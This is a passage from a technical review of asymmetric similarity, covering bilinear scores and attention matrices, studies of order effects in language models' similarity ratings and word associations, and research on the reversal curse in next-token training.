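A third approach uses two vectors for each word. Word2vec learns one vector for a word as the centre of a passage and another for it as part of the context, and users usually discard the second. Torabi Asr, Zinkov and Jones (2018), in *Querying Word Embeddings for Similarity and Relatedness*, kept both. The cosine between the word vector for "stork" and the context vector for "baby" generally changes when the two words swap roles. They compared these scores with data in which people had named things related to 100 objects. The score from the cue's word vector to the answer's context vector had a rank correlation of 0.24 to 0.26 with how often people gave each answer, depending on the settings. The usual cosine reached 0.19 to 0.23 and the reversed score 0.20. For ratings of similarity, where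 order played no part, the usual cosine did best, at 0.41 to 0.44. The advantage on related words is small, but the direction that scores higher need not follow a fixed ranking of words, as it does with the softmax.

### Splitting a score into two parts

A bilinear score applies the same idea with a single vector per item. The score is a'Mb, where M is a square matrix, or table of numbers, and a' is the vector a written as a row. It multiplies each entry of a by each entry of b and by the matching number in M, then adds up the results. If M is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, a'Mb is the dot product.

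Transposing a matrix means turning its rows into columns, and M' stands for the transpose of M. Exchanging the two inputs has the same effect as transposing M:

b'Ma = a'M'b

This holds because both sides add up the same products. Any square matrix is also the sum of a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part N:

S = (M + M')/2 and N = (M − M')/2

Transposing S leaves it unchanged, while transposing N reverses the sign of every entry. Therefore

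a'Mb = a'Sb + a'Nb

b'Ma = a'Sb − a'Nb

The average of the two scores is the part that does not depend on order, and half their difference is the part that does.

Take a = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6) again, and let M have the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). Then a'Mb is 0.8 + 2×0.6 = 2.0, while b'Ma is 0.8. The symmetric part of M has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and contributes 1.4 to both scores. The antisymmetric part has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and contributes 0.6 to the first score and −0.6 to the second.

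A bilinear score can also represent cycles, which lengths and softmax ratios cannot. If three vectors of length 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, the antisymmetric matrix above gives a score of about 0.87 from the first to the second, from the second to the third, and from the third back to the first. The relation "beats" has such a cycle in games like rock, paper, scissors, though "is a kind of" does not.

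A measure can use a matrix learned from data and still be symmetric. In *Comparing in context*, Apallius de Vos, van den Boogerd and colleagues (2022) trained a version of cosine to match people's similarity ratings. For pairs of clothing words, it raised the correlation with the ratings from 0.14 to 0.55 when the vectors came from BERT, an early transformer. To keep the measure symmetric, they chose a matrix of the form B'B, which equals its own transpose for any B.

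A directed relation may also work with a symmetric comparison if the direction enters earlier. For example, a'Mb is the dot product of a with Mb, so the comparison is symmetric once M has transformed b. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) tests RotatE and PairRE, two systems that complete facts such as "Paris is the capital of …". Both transform the entities' vectors in a way that depends on the relation and on which side of it each entity is. Cosine worked best for the final comparison in 14 of 16 set-ups, and Euclidean distance worked best in the other two. Three scores that kept the length of one or both vectors did not perform best in any set-up.

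Researchers can learn a separate matrix M for each relation and use it as a probe. Some have looked for bilinear structure in how trained models store facts. Transformers also compute bilinear scores explicitly in attention.

### Attention as a bilinear score

The query and key matrices that attention uses to compare two tokens combine into a single matrix M. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the tokens' activations, and Q and K the query and key matrices, the score is

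(Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ) = xᵢ'Q'Kxⱼ = xᵢ'Mxⱼ, with M = Q'K

Each attention head, one of several units that compute attention in parallel within a layer, has its own M. The antisymmetric part of M is one of three sources of asymmetry in attention. The softmax then applied over the tokens can also produce asymmetry, even if M is symmetric. The third source is that, in models that generate text, a token cannot attend to the tokens after it.

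Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, asked how training shapes M. They compared decoder models such as GPT, which learn to predict each token from the ones before it, with encoder models such as BERT, which learn to fill in missing tokens from the text on both sides. Each training step changes M by an amount proportional to a sum of terms

βᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ'

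where token j helps to predict token i. The number βᵢⱼ reflects how much token j contributes to the error in that prediction. The matrix xᵢxⱼ' contains every product of an entry of xᵢ with an entry of xⱼ, and its transpose is xⱼxᵢ'.

In an encoder, each of two tokens can help to predict the other, so the pair contributes βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ' + βⱼᵢxⱼxᵢ', which is symmetric if the two β are equal. Saponati and colleagues argue that they are nearly equal, so training should make M more symmetric. In a decoder, only the earlier token helps to predict the later one, so the pair contributes just one of the two terms. Each column of xᵢxⱼ' is xᵢ multiplied by one entry of the context token xⱼ. A token that serves as context for many later tokens therefore keeps adding to the same columns. Saponati and colleagues derive from this that M should have more unusually large columns than unusually large rows.

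To test the two predictions, they defined two scores. Write |M|² for the sum of the squared entries of M, which always equals |S|² + |N|². The symmetry score is

2(|S|² − |N|²) / |M|²

The symmetry score is positive when the symmetric part is larger than the antisymmetric part. The directionality score is (R − C)/(R + C), where R is the total length of the unusually long rows and C is the total length of the unusually long columns. It is negative when C is larger than R.

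Saponati and colleagues found that encoders had higher symmetry scores than decoders in every family of models they examined, including text, image and audio models. The decoders had higher directionality scores. The researchers also trained 12-layer models of both kinds from scratch. Both scores began at zero, and the same differences developed during training. This makes the explanation more convincing than comparing only finished models, which can differ in many other ways.

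A symmetry score near zero means that a matrix's symmetric and antisymmetric parts are about equally large, as in a random matrix, not that the matrix has little asymmetry. Having large columns is also different from having a large antisymmetric part. Both scores describe which tokens in a text attend to which, so an encoder with a fairly symmetric M could still represent in its activations or feedforward layers that dogs are animals and not the reverse.

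Changing the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of M separately gives some evidence of what each does. Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*, did this in three models that describe images, to see whether the models would mention fewer objects that were not there. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, weakening the strongest components of the symmetric part lowered a standard hallucination score from 31.4 to 29.5, while weakening those of the antisymmetric part left it almost unchanged, at 31.6. The antisymmetric edit did, however, lower the model's score on yes-or-no questions about which objects an image contains, from 86.2 to 82.9. In the other two models, weakening the symmetric part changed the hallucination score by less than half a point, so the evidence that the two parts do different things comes mainly from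 one model.

### Matrices that look the same when transposed

Some summaries of an attention matrix discard the direction of comparison. For example, a matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions, and a matrix always has the same singular values as its transpose. The matrix M from the worked example and its transpose both have singular values of about 2.41 and 0.41, although transposing M swaps the scores of 2.0 and 0.8.

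In *Self-Attention as Transport*, Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) apply this to methods that try to detect hallucinations from attention. They study the table of attention weights that a head computes for a particular text, after the softmax and a further normalization, rather than the learned matrix M. They prove that any diagnostic based only on the singular values of this table, or only on its symmetric part, gives the same result for the table and its transpose, so it cannot show which way information flows. The theorem covers several published methods, including LapEigvals and part of LLM-Check. They also prove a converse, that the size of the antisymmetric part limits how much a well-behaved diagnostic can change when the table is transposed.

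The size of a table's antisymmetric part, N, does not show the direction of the asymmetry either. Dahlem and colleagues use a coefficient G to measure how far a table is from being symmetric. Transposing the table changes N to −N, which is equally large, so G stays the same. The symmetry score of Saponati and colleagues has the same limitation. Their directionality score does distinguish a matrix from its transpose, because exchanging the rows and columns reverses the score's sign.

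How much the theorem matters in practice depends on the model. In a decoder, attention runs only from later tokens to earlier ones, so a head could not have produced the transpose of its own table unless every token attended only to itself. The theorem is more of a problem for encoders, and the underlying fact about singular values applies equally to a learned matrix for a directed relation. The lost information may not matter much for detecting hallucinations, because most of the useful signal in Dahlem and colleagues' experiments on decoders was in the symmetric part.

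### Faults that have nothing to do with direction

Cosine has other faults that critics sometimes confuse with its symmetry. One is that the cosines from some models are partly arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies simple linear models like those used to recommend films. Such a model predicts how much a user will like a film from the dot product of a user vector and a film vector. Multiplying the first entry of every film vector by 3 and dividing the first entry of every user vector by 3 keeps all the predictions the same but changes the cosines between films. Two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. After the change they are at (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Tripling the second entry instead would give −0.8. For some of the models studied, nothing in training favours one of these versions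 over another, while for others the choice depends on regularization, the penalty that keeps the numbers small during training.

Steck and colleagues derived this for linear models and only warned that something similar could happen in deep ones. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem is the training, not cosine. If training forces every vector to have length 1, this freedom disappears, since stretching one entry would generally break the constraint. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) argues more generally that any invertible linear change of coordinates preserves the information in a set of vectors but can change their cosines. It therefore recommends quantities that do not depend on the coordinates.

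Whether a bilinear score has a direction does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If an invertible change of coordinates T turns a into Ta and b into Tb, some new matrix gives exactly the same scores as M did, and its symmetric and antisymmetric parts contribute the same amounts as M's did. Cosine has no matrix to adjust, so its value can change, but it stays symmetric in any coordinates.

The other fault is anisotropy, meaning that the vectors vary much more in a few directions than in the rest. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compares 19 metrics on 19 encoders (here, any models that turn text into vectors), using seven sets of sentence pairs. In GPT-2, one coordinate accounts for 41% of the variance, and the average cosine between two random sentences is 0.996. When almost every pair scores close to 1, differences in meaning are hard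 to see.

Ten of the encoders, including most of those trained to compare texts, had well-spread vectors. On these, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with the correct answers by an average of only 0.001. On the nine anisotropic encoders, the average gain was 0.055. The best alternatives on the anisotropic encoders limit the influence of any single large entry, for example by using only the rank order of the entries. The gains hardly changed when Parupudi scaled every vector to length 1, so vector length does not explain them.

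Parupudi also removed the ten directions with the most variance from each anisotropic encoder. Cosine's average correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.42, and the advantage of the alternatives fell by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%. The high-variance directions may have contained other things, but this control makes it likely that anisotropy was the main problem. This matters for interpretability because eight of the nine encoders were ordinary language models, including BERT and GPT-2, that had not been trained to compare texts. Subtracting an average vector, as researchers do for concept vectors, removes what all the vectors share but does not stop one coordinate from varying far more than the others.

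Fixing anisotropy does not capture which of two sentences implies the other, because the alternatives to cosine in Parupudi's comparison are also symmetric and give the same score when the sentences are swapped. Two of the seven datasets test this kind of implication. For example, "a dog is running" implies "an animal is running", but not the reverse. On these two datasets, cosine's correlation with the correct answers was only 0.12 for the anisotropic encoders, and the best alternative raised it by about 0.06.

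## Do language models judge similarity asymmetrically?

Language models sometimes rate the similarity of two things differently when their order is swapped, but there is little evidence that they do so for the same reasons as people. The probability a model assigns to one word given another also often differs from the probability in the reverse direction, but this may reflect only how common the two words are. Neither result is evidence that a model can tell a one-way relation from one that holds both ways.

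### The country pairs

*Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (Uprety, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on Tversky and Gati's 21 country pairs: Mistral 7B, three sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each prompt, the model had to rate the similarity of one pair, in one order, from 0 to 20. Combining the eight models with three prompt wordings and four temperatures, from 0.001 to 1.5, gave 96 settings. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is, and near 0 the model almost always gives its most probable answer.

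For each setting, a one-sided t-test checked whether scores were higher when the less prominent country came first, as in the human data. Uprety and colleagues also asked about both orders within a single prompt, where they expected equal scores. They report nine settings with a significant effect in the human direction and no significant difference when both orders shared a prompt, although their table lists only eight:

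| Wording | Model | Temperature | p-value | Scores with both orders in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the degree to which A is similar to B" | Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 0.036 | no significant difference |
| | Llama 2 13B | 1.5 | 0.034 | no significant difference |
| | GPT-4 | 0.5 | 0.035 | identical |
| "is A similar to B" | Llama 3 8B | 0.001 | 0.022 | identical |
| | Llama 3 8B | 0.5 | 0.018 | identical |
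| "how similar are A and B" | Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 0.024 | no significant difference |
| | Mistral 7B | 1.5 | 0.046 | no significant difference |
| | Llama 2 70B | 0.5 | 0.017 | no significant difference (p = 0.051) |

At a 5% threshold, about five of the 96 tests would be significant even if order made no difference. The lowest p-value in the table is 0.017, while a standard correction for 96 tests would require about 0.0005. GPT-4 shows the effect with the wording closest to the original experiment, but only at one of the four temperatures. The tests were one-sided, so they could not detect a model that reliably rated the pairs in the opposite direction. Uprety and colleagues conclude that the models largely do not show significant asymmetry.

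Three of the eight effects come from the question "how similar are A and B", which makes neither country the subject. Tversky expected no asymmetry with this wording, so his explanation does not fit these three effects. The requirement that scores be equal when both orders appear in the same prompt is also doubtful. Uprety and colleagues assumed that most people would give the same score twice, but Aguilar and Medin found an asymmetry only when the same person rated both orders in succession.

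No one seems to have published the same test on newer models. It would be worth doing because researchers also use similarity ratings to map models' concepts. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers collect ratings of many pairs into a matrix. In one example, GPT-3's similarity ratings of musical notes fell as the interval between two notes grew but rose again at an octave. Such a matrix cannot show asymmetry if researchers ask about each pair in only one order or average the two orders.

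### Position in the prompt

Swapping two countries in a prompt changes which one is the subject, but it also changes which one comes first, and models are often sensitive to position alone. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared them again in the reverse order. A consistent judge would prefer the same answer both times, but the average error rate on this check was 31.4%, and the most stable model's was 24.4%. Wu and Griffiths found in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* that many models' position biases differ from people's, and that these biases are stronger in newer models than in their predecessors.

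Not every experiment finds a position bias. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that whether the man or the woman came first did not significantly change ratings by GPT-4o, Claude or people. However, some of Claude's average ratings were at the very end of the scale, which leaves little room for an order effect.

The bias can also depend on whether two items share a prompt. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) gave models 200 pairs of candidates, with one described by positive adjectives first and the other by negative adjectives first. When both candidates were in the same prompt, ChatGPT preferred the one whose positive adjectives came first. In separate prompts, it usually rated them equally, but when its ratings differed, it clearly preferred the one whose negative adjectives came first. Something similar could explain why some models in the country experiment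 gave different scores in separate prompts and identical ones in a shared prompt.

The usual remedy for position bias is to present every pair in both orders, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) did with pairs of moral dilemmas. Averaging the two answers removes much of the bias, but it would also remove any real asymmetry in similarity. To separate the two, a researcher could vary position and role independently. "How similar is North Korea to China?" and "Compared with China, how similar is North Korea?" have the same subject but name the countries in opposite orders. The two questions should get the same score if only role matters. If only position matters, the second should get the same score as "How similar is China to North Korea?"

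A real asymmetry should also persist when the question is reworded. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) developed a way to check this for probabilities. He asked seven recent models for several probabilities that should be consistent with one another, and repeated some questions in three wordings to separate inconsistencies that persisted from those that varied with the wording. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the variation from rewording was 0.16 in log-odds, twice the size of the persistent inconsistency. (Near 50%, 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points.) For Claude Opus 5.5, the variation was 0.34, and he detected no persistent inconsistency. The same design would suit similarity ratings, where the asymmetry in human judgments is small enough that a change of wording could hide it.

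### Word associations in BERT

Researchers can also look at the probabilities a model gives to words instead of asking it for ratings. *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?* compared BERT's predictions of hidden words with three collections of people's free associations. In the human data, P(b|a) is the share of responses to the cue word a that were b. The comparison covers only pairs in which people gave each word at least once as a response to the other, so it leaves out the most one-sided associations.

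To estimate P(b|a) from BERT, the researchers found Wikipedia paragraphs that contained both words, hid b in each one and recorded the probability that BERT gave to b. They added up these probabilities and divided by the number of paragraphs that contained a:

P(b|a) = (1/n(a)) Σ q(b|c)

Here n(a) is the number of paragraphs containing a, and q(b|c) is the probability BERT gives b when b is hidden in paragraph c. The sum runs over the paragraphs that contain both words. The researchers then took the logarithm of P(b|a)/P(a|b) for each pair and calculated its rank correlation with the same log ratio in the human data. For older embeddings, they used a softmax.

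They also tested how well each model predicted people's similarity ratings in three standard datasets:

| Model | Asymmetry: Edinburgh | Asymmetry: Florida | Asymmetry: Small World of Words | Similarity: MEN | Similarity: SimLex-999 | Similarity: WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| GloVe | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| BERT-base | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
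| BERT-large | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

BERT-large predicted the asymmetries best. Its correlations are not far below those between the human collections, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.68 for the largest group of pairs. But BERT did much worse than the older embeddings at predicting similarity on two of the three datasets.

The comparison is uneven, however, because the similarity scores for word2vec and GloVe are cosines while those for BERT are not. BERT's vector for a word changes with context, so the researchers used √(P(b|a) × P(a|b)), which has the same value in both orders. They admit that using this in place of cosine is hard to justify. They also cite earlier work that extracted one vector per word from BERT's first layer. Cosines between those vectors had correlations of 0.20, 0.32 and 0.39 with the same three sets of ratings. The substitute measure is therefore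 not the only reason for BERT's poor result on similarity, but that result doesn't show that BERT represents similarity badly in general.

### What word frequency explains

The result on asymmetry has a different problem, because the formula for P(b|a) has word frequency built into it. Dividing one direction by the other gives

P(b|a) / P(a|b) = [n(b) / n(a)] × [average q(b|c) / average q(a|c)]

where both averages are over the paragraphs that contain both words. Only the second factor comes from BERT. Take the earlier example of 1,000 texts, of which 50 mention dogs, 200 mention animals and 40 mention both. Suppose that in those 40 texts BERT gives the hidden word an average probability of 0.4 when it is "animal" and 0.5 when it is "dog". Then P(animal|dog) is 40 × 0.4/50 = 0.32, and P(dog|animal) is 40 × 0.5/200 = 0.10. The ratio is 3.2, although BERT predicted "dog" better than "animal".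 The counts alone gave a ratio of 4, and BERT reduced it.

If BERT guessed every hidden word perfectly, the ratio would be exactly n(b)/n(a). The same is true of any single joint distribution, meaning one consistent set of probabilities for every combination of a and b. Bayes' rule then requires that

P(b|a) / P(a|b) = P(b) / P(a)

Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, write the same identity as P(a|b)/P(a) = P(b|a)/P(b). This means that a makes b more likely by the same factor as b makes a more likely, so no asymmetry remains after adjusting for how common the words are.

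The study compared BERT with other embeddings but not with word frequency alone, so the correlations do not show how much BERT contributed. A correlation with human asymmetries also does not require a directed relation between the words. BERT-large had correlations of 0.50 to 0.58 for pairs in which one word is a kind of the other, and 0.41 to 0.59 for synonyms, whose relation holds in both directions.

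Free-association data need not satisfy the identity, because the experimenter chooses the cues, so the data do not come from a single joint distribution. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Small World of Words, in which about 100 people saw each cue and gave three responses. The probability of answering "stork" with "baby" and the probability of answering "baby" with "stork" come from separate questions, so their ratio need not match the two words' relative frequency in text or among responses.

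Frequency still matters a great deal. Jones and colleagues attribute part of the stork and baby asymmetry to people's tendency to give common words whatever the cue, and part to something like an asymmetry in similarity. A general version of the rule they used to model such choices is

P(b|a) = β(b) s(a, b) / Z(a)

where β(b) is a bias towards the response b, s(a, b) is a symmetric similarity, and Z(a) is the total of β × s over all possible responses to a. The ratio of the two directions is then β(b)Z(b) / β(a)Z(a). Even if β is exactly proportional to word frequency, the totals can make the ratio differ from the frequency ratio.

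A model's answers to separate prompts need not satisfy the identity either. For a model that writes from left to right, the two prompts concern different events. The model may give "butter" a high probability after "bread and" but give "bread" a low one after "butter and", because people seldom write the words in that order. Bayes' rule relates the probability that "butter" follows "bread" to the probability that "bread" came before "butter", but it doesn't limit how often "bread" follows "butter".

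For models like BERT, the conditional probabilities may be inconsistent with each other. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) explains why using a vocabulary of two words and texts of two words. There are four possible texts, and their probabilities must add up to 1, so three numbers determine the joint distribution. But a model that predicts either word from the other gives four separate probabilities, one for each combination of position and value of the other word, and nothing in its design makes them fit a single joint distribution.

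Wagner and colleagues tested this by hiding two adjacent words and calculating the probability of the pair in two ways, filling in either the left word or the right word first. The two results would match if they came from a single joint distribution. None of the models was consistent, and the discrepancies were larger for left-to-right models, which had to follow an instruction to fill the gaps. Among models like BERT, larger ones tended to be more consistent, while the trend was reversed for left-to-right models.

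The probabilities that models state in words are a separate matter. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that these often broke the rules of probability in ways that resemble human errors. The best recent models do better, with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 consistent to within about two percentage points on average in Potash's tests. But he tested a different rule, the law of total probability, and gave the models the relevant evidence in the prompt, so his result does not show that their word associations obey Bayes' rule.

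Two checks would help to show what an asymmetry in associations reflects. One is to compare pairs with the same frequency ratio but different relations. If "dog" and "animal" are more asymmetric than other pairs in which one word is four times as common but neither is a kind of the other, and this holds over many examples, then frequency is not the whole explanation. The other check uses three words and multiplies the ratios around a loop:

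[P(b|a) / P(a|b)] × [P(c|b) / P(b|c)] × [P(a|c) / P(c|a)]

If each ratio is P(b)/P(a), or any other ratio built from one number per word, the terms cancel and the product is 1. A product that reliably differs from 1 would rule out both frequency and the choice rule above. A product of 1 would not show that frequency is the cause, because the choice rule also gives 1, and so could a hierarchy in which each word has its own level of generality.

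*The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (2024) provides suitable data, with responses from Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku to more than 10,000 cues. However, many associations are rare, so a loop would need enough responses in all six directions to keep chance from dominating the product.

### Knowing that a relation runs one way

Recognizing that a relation cannot be reversed is different from being sensitive to order. *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2025) tested this recognition with facts from Wikidata, a public database. Each example pairs a sentence with a copy in which its two items are swapped. If the relation is symmetric, as with "is a sibling of", the first sentence implies the second. If it is antisymmetric, as with "is part of", the first contradicts the second.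 For example, if Nibong station is part of Singapore's light rail network, the network cannot be part of the station. The dataset has 400,000 examples but only 14 relations. A second version replaces the names with Wikidata's code numbers so that models cannot rely on knowledge about the items.

Guessing gives 50%. RoBERTa-large, a model similar to BERT, scored 48.3% with names and 49.7% with codes. A version already trained to judge whether one sentence implies another scored 51.2% with names and 56.7% with codes. Yuan and Vlachos then retrained RoBERTa-large in four ways, using 48 to 400 examples, and every version scored 100% with both names and codes. The retraining also lowered performance on a general test of implication between sentences by 5.8% to 21.5%, depending on the method.

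The low scores before retraining are weaker evidence than they seem that the models lacked the relevant information. The researchers gave each test example the label of its nearest neighbour in the model's vector space. This method can give the wrong label even if the vectors contain the information, for example when sentences about the same subject lie closer together than sentences with the same kind of relation. The models were also small encoders, and the work dates from 2023, so the scores can't be used to judge what current chatbots have learned.

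The perfect scores after training are just as hard to interpret, because the correct answer depends only on which of the 14 relations appears in the sentence, and the same relations appear in training and in the test. A model can get everything right by learning one label for each relation, such as "contradiction" for "is part of". Yuan and Vlachos expected the perfect scores because the answer does not depend on the items. Testing the model on relations absent from training would show whether it had learned anything more general.

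Even then, the test would not show whether a model can identify the direction of a relation. The dataset uses each sentence of a pair in turn as the starting point, even the false one, and labels the pair "contradiction" either way. A model can label the pair correctly because the station and the network cannot each be part of the other, without identifying which is part of which. To test whether it can identify the direction, a researcher has to ask it whether each sentence is true.

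## Why can a model learn "A is B" and fail at "B is A"?

A true-or-false question gives the model both items. When a question gives one item and asks for the other, a model may answer correctly in only one direction. This is the reversal curse, described earlier with the example of Bruno, the oldest dog in the village. Most of the evidence indicates that it results from the order in which the training text mentions the two items.

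### What counts as a reversal

"A is B" and "B is A" are shorthand that can mislead. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) write a fact as A R B, where R is a relation, and its reverse as B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation. For example, the reverse of "Alice's husband is Bob" is "Bob's wife is Alice", which changes both the relation word and the order of the names. "Is a sibling of" is its own inverse, so swapping the names is enough. The reverse of "a dog is a kind of animal" is "one kind of animal is the dog", not "an animal is a kind of dog", which is false. A model that assigns a low probability to the false sentence is right, and this is not the reversal curse. Jeon and colleagues call the opposite mistake, reversing a fact that does not allow it, over-reversal.

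The order in which a text mentions two people or things can vary independently of the direction of the relation between them. "Tom is the father of Ben" and "Ben's father is Tom" state the same relation in opposite orders. The reversal curse mainly concerns the order of mention.

The failure also concerns only what a model has stored in its weights. GPT-4 could already infer "B is A" in 2023 when the prompt contained "A is B". Both names are then in the prompt, and attention gives the model access to either one, regardless of which came first.

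### The experiments that named the curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, used invented celebrities, so that no model could have met the facts before. They fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on short statements. For 30 celebrities the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 others the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always in the same order. The largest GPT-3 model then answered new questions about these people:

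| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The near-zero scores could have hidden partial learning, so Berglund and colleagues also checked the probabilities. Given a description, the models assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set, with no significant difference in any of 12 training runs across four model sizes. Changing the training settings, using a different family of models and adding other facts in both orders did not help either.

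Order also mattered for instructions. Llama-1 models trained on instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer" gave the right answer more than 80% of the time. When the instructions mentioned the answer before the question, the models were right less than 7% of the time.

Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts by asking GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it answered correctly only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son.

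This result is weaker evidence than the one on invented people. The 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so the comparison favours naming the parent. One question also contains a famous name and the other an obscure one, so the two differ in more than order. Berglund and colleagues could not inspect GPT-4's training data, and they call their conclusions from this test tentative.

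### Newer models

On well-documented facts, the gap is now much smaller. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The answer to a direct question is the item that comes later in the source text, and the answer to a reverse question is the earlier one. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse questions. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, its gap fell from 9 points to 2.

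Part of this gap may come from how Calderon and colleagues decided which facts a model had stored. They gave the model the source text up to the later item and checked whether it could supply that item. This test goes in the same direction as the direct questions, so it may select facts that are easier to recall in that direction.

A newer model still fails almost completely to reverse facts that researchers teach it in only one order. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 4B, a reasoning-oriented model, on facts from the T-REx collection. The model recalled 100% of them in the trained order and none in reverse. Answers were limited to 32 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

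The difference probably arises because ordinary text states many facts in both orders, so a model may answer a reverse question because it has read the reverse statement, not because it has inferred it. Reading both orders helps less with rare facts. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of training text because of Zipf's law, by which a few items account for most mentions and most appear rarely.

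### What next-token training rewards

Suppose a training text consists of three tokens, A, R and B. The training loss is

−log P(A) − log P(R | A) − log P(B | A, R)

Training lowers this sum, so it raises the probability of B after A and R. The first term also trains the model to predict A, but without B in the context. The reverse question depends on P(A | B, R⁻¹), which is not in the sum.

Bayes' rule can't turn the probability that B follows A into the probability that A follows B. It can only give the probability that A came before B, and to answer the reverse question the model has to predict what comes after B. Similarly, how often "and butter" follows "bread" doesn't determine how often "and bread" follows "butter".

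Since the same weights serve every prediction, training on one order could still improve the other as a side effect. Jeon and colleagues show why this doesn't happen in a simplified one-layer model. Let the entry Y(C, X) of a matrix Y be the amount by which the input token X raises the score of C as the next token, before the softmax. If the text is "A B", the gradient for B's prediction involves only the entries for the input A:

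- Y(B, A) rises in proportion to 1 − P(B | A).
- Y(C, A) falls in proportion to P(C | A), for every other token C.
- Y(C, B) does not change, for any C.

If the vocabulary has four tokens and every entry starts at 0, each token has a probability of 0.25. After one step of size 1, Y(B, A) is 0.75 and the other three entries for the input A are −0.25. P(B | A) rises to about 0.48 and approaches 1 with more training. P(A | B) stays at 0.25 because training never changes the entries for the input B.

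If Y had to be symmetric, raising Y(B, A) would raise Y(A, B) by the same amount, and the model would learn both orders at once. It would also learn false reversals, since training on "dog, animal" would make "dog" more likely after "animal" regardless of how the two are related.

Other training objectives give different results, which supports this account. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks. After training on text that put the description before the name, the models were given the name and asked for the description. GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%.

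### Order or meaning?

A model might also fail because it has not learned that "father" and "son" are inverses. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this possibility from the effect of order. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about invented people. For some people, the text stated both a fact and its inverse, so the models could learn how relations such as father and son fit together. For others, it gave only one statement, such as "Tom is the father of Ben". That leaves four ways to ask about the fact:

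| | Same order (Tom → Ben) | Reverse order (Ben → Tom) |
|---|---|---|
| Same relation | Tom is the father of whom? | Who is the father of Ben? |
| Inverse relation | Who is the son of Tom? | Ben is the son of whom? |

Accuracy on "Who is the son of Tom?" rose above 95% under suitable training conditions, while accuracy on "Who is the father of Ben?" peaked at around 50%. If the models had not learned the inverse, the questions about sons would have been the harder ones. Questions in the reverse order were much harder for both relations, and also for symmetric relations such as friendship, which have no separate inverse to learn.

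Zhu and colleagues also included facts about jobs, which the training text stated in both orders, and the models did almost equally well in either direction. Together, these results are good evidence that the order of the training text caused the failure in these models. But the study covers few relations, and none is a hierarchy such as "is a kind of".

### An empty block in a weight matrix

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) derives the failure differently, using a one-layer transformer that learns the husbands of N women and is then tested on those men's wives. The input is a name and a relation word. Attention gives the two equal weight, and a matrix W converts them into a score for every possible answer.

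A model's margin is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. Ma and colleagues use an earlier result about gradient descent. Many matrices can fit the training facts with a margin of at least 1, and training tends towards the one whose singular values have the smallest sum. They prove that if this matrix is unique and the model has learned only the husbands, then its margin between the right wife and every other wife is exactly 0. W has this form:

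| | Input: a wife's name | Input: a husband's name |
|---|---|---|
| Output: a wife's name | same value for every pair | 0 |
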